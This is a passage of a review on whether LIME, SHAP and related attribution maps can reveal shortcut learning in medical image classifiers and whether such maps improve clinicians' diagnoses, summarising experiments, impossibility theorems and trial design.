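Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP over the other post hoc methods for checking a network such as ResNet50 for shortcuts. Their results reasonably support this for small, visible tags, but the experiment was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew what the signal was and where to look for it. They also chose images where the signal decided the prediction, and they didn't test whether a person would notice it.

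### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case, in which the shortcut is not known in advance. They trained networks on hand radiographs (to estimate bone age), knee radiographs (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as a shortcut network if more than 85% of those images switched to the class with the planted signal. For a network to count as normal, fewer than 10% could switch for any signal and class.

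The study tested four gradient-based attribution methods, but not LIME or SHAP. Of the four, integrated gradients was the most closely related to SHAP. The table gives structural similarities for the hand radiographs with the tag, and its "ideal map" marks only the tag.

| What they compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, with the ideal map | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
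| Normal network's map of a tagged image, with the ideal map | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Both networks' maps of an image without a tag | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps mark the tag if the image contains one and the network uses it. The second row shows that the maps can also give false alarms, because they partly resembled the ideal map even when the network ignored the tag. KernelSHAP should be less prone to this error, because a tag that never changes the score has a Shapley value of zero.

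The third row represents an engineer who checks only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't expose the shortcut in that case. The Guided Backpropagation maps did look much the same for the two networks. The other methods' maps had low similarity, but the study doesn't report how much the maps of two normal networks differ. Young and colleagues found that two networks trained for the same task can produce noticeably different maps without any planted signal.

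The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a shortcut network, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. Telling people about possible shortcuts in advance didn't lower the SmoothGrad median further, but it lowered the median to 2 for people who received TCAV explanations, which test whether a network responds to a concept the user names.

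### Information in the maps that people can't see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) is a direct reply to this work. Its first objection is to the similarity measure in the table's first row. Cardozo and colleagues constructed perfect maps and maps of pure random noise for a toy task, and the noise scored 0.965 on this measure, compared with 1.000 for the perfect maps. Because the measure barely separates the two, it is of little use for evaluating a real explanation method.

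The researchers replaced the measure with a prediction task. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. A separate classifier then predicted from a single map which kind of network had produced it. They trained this classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean that the maps contained no usable information.

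The maps came from integrated gradients, and the images were computer-generated shapes. On dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, the classifier's accuracy was 0.80 when the planted signal was a small square in the corner, 0.83 when it was a stripe and 0.72 when it was noise over the whole image. On 3dshapes, a collection of colored objects in a room, accuracy was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three signals. It remained almost perfect there even on images from an unrelated class with no planted signal, where a person would see nothing suspicious in the map.

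So the maps can contain information about a shortcut that people can't see in them. This information would be difficult to use, because the classifier needs a hundred example networks that rely on the shortcut, and a hospital can only train those if it already knows what the shortcut is. Cardozo and colleagues say that the classifier has "sufficient prior knowledge". Their result is a reason to develop better ways of reading maps, but it doesn't show that a radiologist or engineer could find an unknown shortcut by looking at the maps.

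### Local markers and properties of the whole image

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives hospital identifiers and image quality as examples of shortcuts that medical classifiers have used. LIME and SHAP are much better suited to finding a classifier's reliance on hospital identifiers than its reliance on image quality.

A hospital's marker sits in one place in the image, so its attribution appears as a bright patch over something a person can recognize as irrelevant.

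Suppose the images from one hospital's machine have a fine texture that raises the score by 0.64, with each of 64 superpixels contributing +0.01. LIME's sampling error can easily be that large, so the map would show faint, irregular color all over, and rescaling the colors would make chance differences look like important regions.

The problem is worse if the classifier can recognize the machine from a small piece of the image. LIME's attributions would then be close to zero, as they were for the lymph node patches that consisted entirely of tumor.

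The pixels used to replace parts of an image can also hide a shortcut. If a classifier relies on the overall brightness of a radiograph, its score will hardly change when LIME fills superpixels with their mean color. With gradient-based SHAP, reference images from the same machine as the scan share its texture, so the texture's effect on the score largely cancels out.

A shortcut based on a patient's age is even harder to detect, because age shows in real anatomy. A classifier might estimate age from the spine and collarbones and use it as a shortcut for heart disease. The map would mark these bones, but they are an ordinary part of the chest, and a reader would not know that the classifier was using them to estimate age.

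The experiments support this reasoning. All the attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tried failed to reveal the blurred background, which is hard to see even when someone knows about it. On dSprites, Cardozo and colleagues' classifier did worst with noise that covered the whole image.

### From one map to a claim about the classifier

Even a map that clearly highlights a marker in one image doesn't show that the classifier relies on markers in general. *ExSum* (2022) discusses a set of COVID-19 radiographs in which most positive images come from one hospital and contain its watermark. When people say that a model relies on the watermark, they mean that it does so on any image that contains it.

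One solution is Spectral Relevance Analysis, which collects maps from many scans and groups similar ones. A cluster of maps marking the same corner would suggest a common shortcut. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that the method worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the label. The second condition is typical of a strong shortcut.

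Another solution is a classifier designed to produce a summary image for each disease, such as Attri-Net, which Sun and colleagues compared with SHAP. In *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to radiographs with an enlarged heart, and the text was clearly legible in the network's summary image for that diagnosis. It also appeared faintly in the summary for edema, although they hadn't deliberately added it to edema cases. They attributed this to a link between the two conditions. This approach doesn't help with a classifier that a hospital already uses, because the summary comes from Attri-Net's own structure.

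### What no rule for reading attributions can guarantee

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit that better images or more samples can't remove. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. These two conditions are essentially the efficiency and additivity of Shapley values, and integrated gradients also meets them. LIME is linear, but its attributions need not add up to the score minus a baseline score, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

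A case with a single feature conveys the idea. Suppose that the feature is the brightness of one region, that it is 0.8 on the patient's scan, and that the baseline is 0. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. Here are three possible classifiers:

| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.8 | Attribution | Effect of a little more brightness |
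|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.60 | Score rises |
| Rises, then falls | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.60 | Score falls |
| Rises, then stays flat | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.60 | No change |

All three have the same attribution, so nobody can tell from +0.60 how the score would respond to a small change in the actual scan. Neural networks are flexible enough to behave in any of these ways. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for such flexible classifiers, a rule that infers this behavior from the attributions can do no better than random guessing. Such rules include "a positive attribution means that increasing the feature raises the score" and "an attribution near zero means that the feature doesn't matter here".

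The theorem proves that such failures are possible, but it doesn't prove that every map of a real network is uninformative. In the table, the attribution still correctly gives the change in score when brightness goes from 0 to 0.8, because completeness requires it to. But with many regions, a Shapley value no longer gives the effect of any one change. LIME is exempt from the theorem, but that isn't a reason to prefer it. In the researchers' experiments on image data, all the methods tested, including LIME, did little better than guessing.

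The theorem limits only what someone can infer from the attributions, so running the classifier on the changed scans avoids the limit. In the example, one extra run at a brightness of 0.85 would distinguish the three classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, with enough runs, someone can answer a precisely stated question with a known chance of error. Their example takes about 20,000 runs, which is comparable to the computation needed for some SHAP maps.

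To test whether a classifier relies on a suspected marker, a hospital could score 200 radiographs with and without the marker and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used essentially this test to find which of their networks relied on a shortcut before they examined any maps. To test a property of the whole image, such as contrast, the hospital could adjust all 200 radiographs to match the contrast of another machine's images and compare the scores. The edited images have to look realistic, for the same reasons as when LIME hides regions. Someone also has to suspect the marker or the contrast first, and an attribution map can help with this.

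In a second impossibility result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of all features can be both faithful and stable when features are collinear, meaning that one can be predicted from another. The order of such a pair is effectively random. A marker that appears on almost every scan with a certain disease is nearly collinear with it, so whether the marker or the disease ranks first could depend on chance. The paper resolves this by averaging SHAP values over several models, but the average no longer explains the one network that a hospital has installed.

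All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the shortcut. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a developer can build a model to mislead both explainers.

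## Whether the maps help clinicians

A doctor who reads an attribution map also has the scan, the patient's history and years of training, so a map might help even if software can't use it to detect errors. Researchers have measured whether people like an explanation, whether it makes them trust the classifier, and whether they make better decisions with it. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but more trust improves decisions when the classifier is right and worsens them when it is wrong.

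*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. For each outcome, the table covers the studies that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust in the AI | 33 | 24 |
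| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions don't all show that explanations helped. One comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map from SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the 0.8 percentage points the map added were not statistically significant. Of the changes the neurosurgeons made because of the maps, 31% were wrong.

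Most of the 51 studies were also small, with a median of 10 participants. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias.

### What people without medical training preferred

Rashid and colleagues asked 20 people to rank four maps of the same photograph by how helpful they were for understanding the classifier's prediction. Each person did this for four everyday photographs.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
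|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

This is evidence only of preference, because participants weren't asked to predict what the classifier would do or to make decisions with the maps. ShapBPT's regions follow object outlines, which probably makes its maps look good on photographs. People might rank the methods differently on radiographs, where outlines are fainter.

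In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021) asked people to decide whether an image showed bleeding. The images came from video capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera. A network did the same task with 98.6% accuracy. Three groups of 20 people judged 16 images without help, then again with explanations. One group saw LIME, another saw KernelSHAP on superpixels, and the third saw CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility), which measures how much the score can move when one region changes and the rest stays the same.

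The participants then looked at 12 more explanations, five of them deliberately incorrect, and said which ones were correct. The table gives the averages.

| | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without explanations, out of 16 | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct decisions with explanations, out of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations judged correctly, out of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
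| Satisfaction, from 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Minutes to finish the study | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

None of the three methods significantly changed the number of correct decisions (p = 0.74 for LIME, 0.46 for SHAP and 0.16 for CIU). The participants were right about 88% of the time without help, which left little room for improvement. SHAP's users were significantly more satisfied than LIME's (p = 0.01), but they took significantly longer (p = 0.01) and made slightly fewer correct decisions. Satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy within the groups too, since the more satisfied users made more correct decisions in the SHAP group but fewer in the LIME group.

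CIU users were significantly better than LIME users at telling correct explanations from incorrect ones (p = 0.018). The LIME and SHAP groups scored only a little higher than the 7 out of 12 that someone would get by calling every explanation correct. Knapič and colleagues, one of whom also published the CIU software, conclude that CIU supported decisions best, but its lead over SHAP in correct decisions is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036, against 0.073 in a two-sided test).

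The participants were mostly people in their 20s and 30s with a university degree in science or technology, and they learned the task from four example cases. An outline around a red patch may help beginners like these, but a gastroenterologist may learn nothing new from it. The participants also never saw the network's prediction, so the study can't show whether the maps would lead anyone to accept a wrong prediction.

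A larger experiment in Ud Din and colleagues' review randomly assigned 118 people to LIME, to a method that traces the score back through the network's layers, or to counterfactuals, which are images edited to change the classifier's answer. Counterfactuals scored higher than the other two methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The review includes this experiment among its clinician studies, although the participants were not medical experts.

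### Clinicians who saw LIME or SHAP maps

The radiologist who scored LIME and SHAP maps of chest radiographs for Rafferty and colleagues judged the maps' quality and didn't use them to make diagnoses. Studies that measured diagnoses are rarer, and most of them tested several explanation methods at once. These are the main ones in Ud Din and colleagues' review:

- In a 2022 study of prostate MRI with 10 radiologists, SHAP and other attribution methods did not improve the detection of lesions. In a 2024 follow-up, also with 10 radiologists, the methods included SHAP and BayLIME. The radiologists found the maps hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly because they marked the wrong places.
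- In a 2025 study of brain hemorrhages on CT, nine clinicians became more accurate. The study used SHAP and three other methods. It compared performance before and after, so the improvement could have come from the AI's prediction or from a second look at the scan.
- In another 2025 study, clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, but the task was to predict which patients needed hospital care. The 10 clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time. The review describes this figure once as covering all explanation formats and once as covering deliberately wrong predictions, which would be much more worrying.

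Surveys are more favorable. In one, 97 clinicians gave explanations of chest radiographs high ratings for understanding and trust. The review that reports this survey describes the explanations as Grad-CAM maps in its text but lists the study under LIME and SHAP in its table. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists two studies, in radiology and dentistry, that used LIME with image classifiers, both of which reported positive perceptions. According to *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, a review of 52 articles on LIME in medical imaging also concluded that it raised clinicians' confidence. None of these findings shows whether the clinicians made better diagnoses.

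### When the AI is wrong

Doctors can follow wrong AI advice even when it comes without a map. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

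A good explanation should reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps did not make them rely less on wrong suggestions. However, the researchers had designed those heatmaps by hand instead of generating them with a real explanation method.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) used maps from real classifiers in a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read the histories and chest radiographs of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each saw three cases with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three from a biased one. Half the participants also saw explanations. Without AI, participants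 were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. In an example from a patient without pneumonia, the model's map highlights bones instead of the lungs, because bone density indicates age. Some clinicians still diagnosed the patient with pneumonia.

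With the biased models, explanations recovered about 2.3 points of clinicians' accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is consistent with a moderate benefit but rules out a full recovery of the lost accuracy.

The explanations were soft heatmaps like those Grad-CAM produces, so the result applies to LIME and SHAP only indirectly. A sharp LIME outline around the collarbone might have been easier to notice, or the other highlighted superpixels might have hidden it. But in the pneumonia example, the map already marked the right evidence and some clinicians didn't act on it, a problem that a more faithful method wouldn't solve.

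Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, 15% of whom were students. The participants rated heatmaps on chest radiographs lower than no explanation for understandability (2.73 against 3.24 out of 5) and for speed (2.06 against 2.64). Half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses of the eight kinds of explanation. However, the participants saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each kind, so the incorrect diagnosis shown with a heatmap may have been harder to spot than the others.

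### How a plausible map can raise trust in a wrong answer

Suppose half of a classifier's effusion flags are wrong, and the map marks a sensible part of the chest for 95% of the flags, right or wrong. A sensible map then contains no information about whether a flag is right, and the chance stays at 50%. But a doctor may assume that wrong flags usually come with strange maps, and that only 40% of them have a sensible one. For this doctor, a sensible map raises the chance that the flag is right to

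$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.40}\approx 0.70$$

Chapagai and colleagues found that the maps of wrong flags usually looked about as sensible as those of correct ones. A doctor whose confidence in a flag rises from 50% to 70% because its map looks sensible has therefore become more confident without any new evidence about the patient.

A map can also seem like a second opinion, although it comes from the same classifier as the score. If the map marks the lower left of the chest, the doctor will probably look there again and may mistake a faint shadow for fluid.

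In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians said that LIME explanations raised their trust, particularly when the key features matched their clinical knowledge. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing a Grad-CAM map in 86.7% of evaluations, but the researchers caution that experts' agreement with a map shows that it is plausible, not how the network reached its answer. An eye-tracking study covered in Ud Din and colleagues' review found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

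Poor maps can make clinicians distrust a model. Seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) complained that the highlighted areas were too broad and often in the wrong place. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. If the classifier is accurate but its map is bad, this distrust could lead a doctor to reject a correct answer.

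### Evidence that explanations help

Some experiments report better decisions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a radiography study in which radiologists were more accurate with local explanations, which highlight features of the case at hand, than with explanations based on typical examples. It also cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. Both results are plausible, since a beginner is more likely to overlook a lesion that a map highlights.

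*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports the largest gain. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. But people usually read a familiar image faster, and a second look can catch mistakes without any map. The maps matched the radiologists' outlines well (average IoU 0.72), so the study shows little about what happens when a map is misleading.

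*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a similar limit because it tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Anything that persuades people to follow the advice will improve accuracy in such a test.

The argument that the maps help developers is stronger. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* discusses networks that predict from a photograph of the face or neck whether a patient will be hard to intubate. A Grad-CAM map that highlights the background or image compression artifacts can reveal a badly trained network before anyone uses it on patients, even if its accuracy figures look fine. LIME and SHAP can serve the same purpose. A developer has time to look at hundreds of maps and can test a suspicion by editing the images and running the network again, which a doctor with one patient and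 one map usually can't do.

### A trial that would measure the benefit

The basic test compares clinicians who see only the classifier's score with clinicians who also see a LIME or SHAP map. Researchers should assign them at random and include a group without AI, as in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a preregistered radiology experiment with a control group and three kinds of AI output.

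Another group of clinicians should see misleading maps without knowing it. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the contributions in an explanation without telling the clinicians. A study of scans could show a map made for another patient with the same finding. If this map helped as much as the real one, the benefit would come from having a map at all, not from what it shows about the classifier.

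The trial also needs enough wrong predictions, reported separately from the correct ones. If a map raises accuracy by $g$ points when the classifier is right and lowers it by $h$ points when it is wrong, and the classifier is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the overall effect is

$$\Delta=(1-e)\,g-e\,h$$

With $g=2$ and $h=10$, the map adds 0.8 points if 10% of the predictions are wrong, but subtracts 1.6 points if 30% are. A map that helps at the hospital where developers trained the classifier could therefore do harm at another where the classifier is wrong more often.

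Clinicians should also record a diagnosis before they see the AI's output, so that errors they had already made aren't blamed on the AI. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without AI, so only 12 were changes from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. Those 12 were 0.2% of all AI-assisted readings but 10% of those with a wrong prediction.

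Such a trial would have to be large. Jabbour and colleagues' interval for the effect of explanations on biased predictions was about 10 points wide with 457 clinicians. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many clinicians, or showing each clinician more than three biased cases. Preference and trust are still worth recording, but as separate results. The trial should also run for months, because none of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed examined whether clinicians learn over time when to trust the AI, or whether they stop looking at the explanations.
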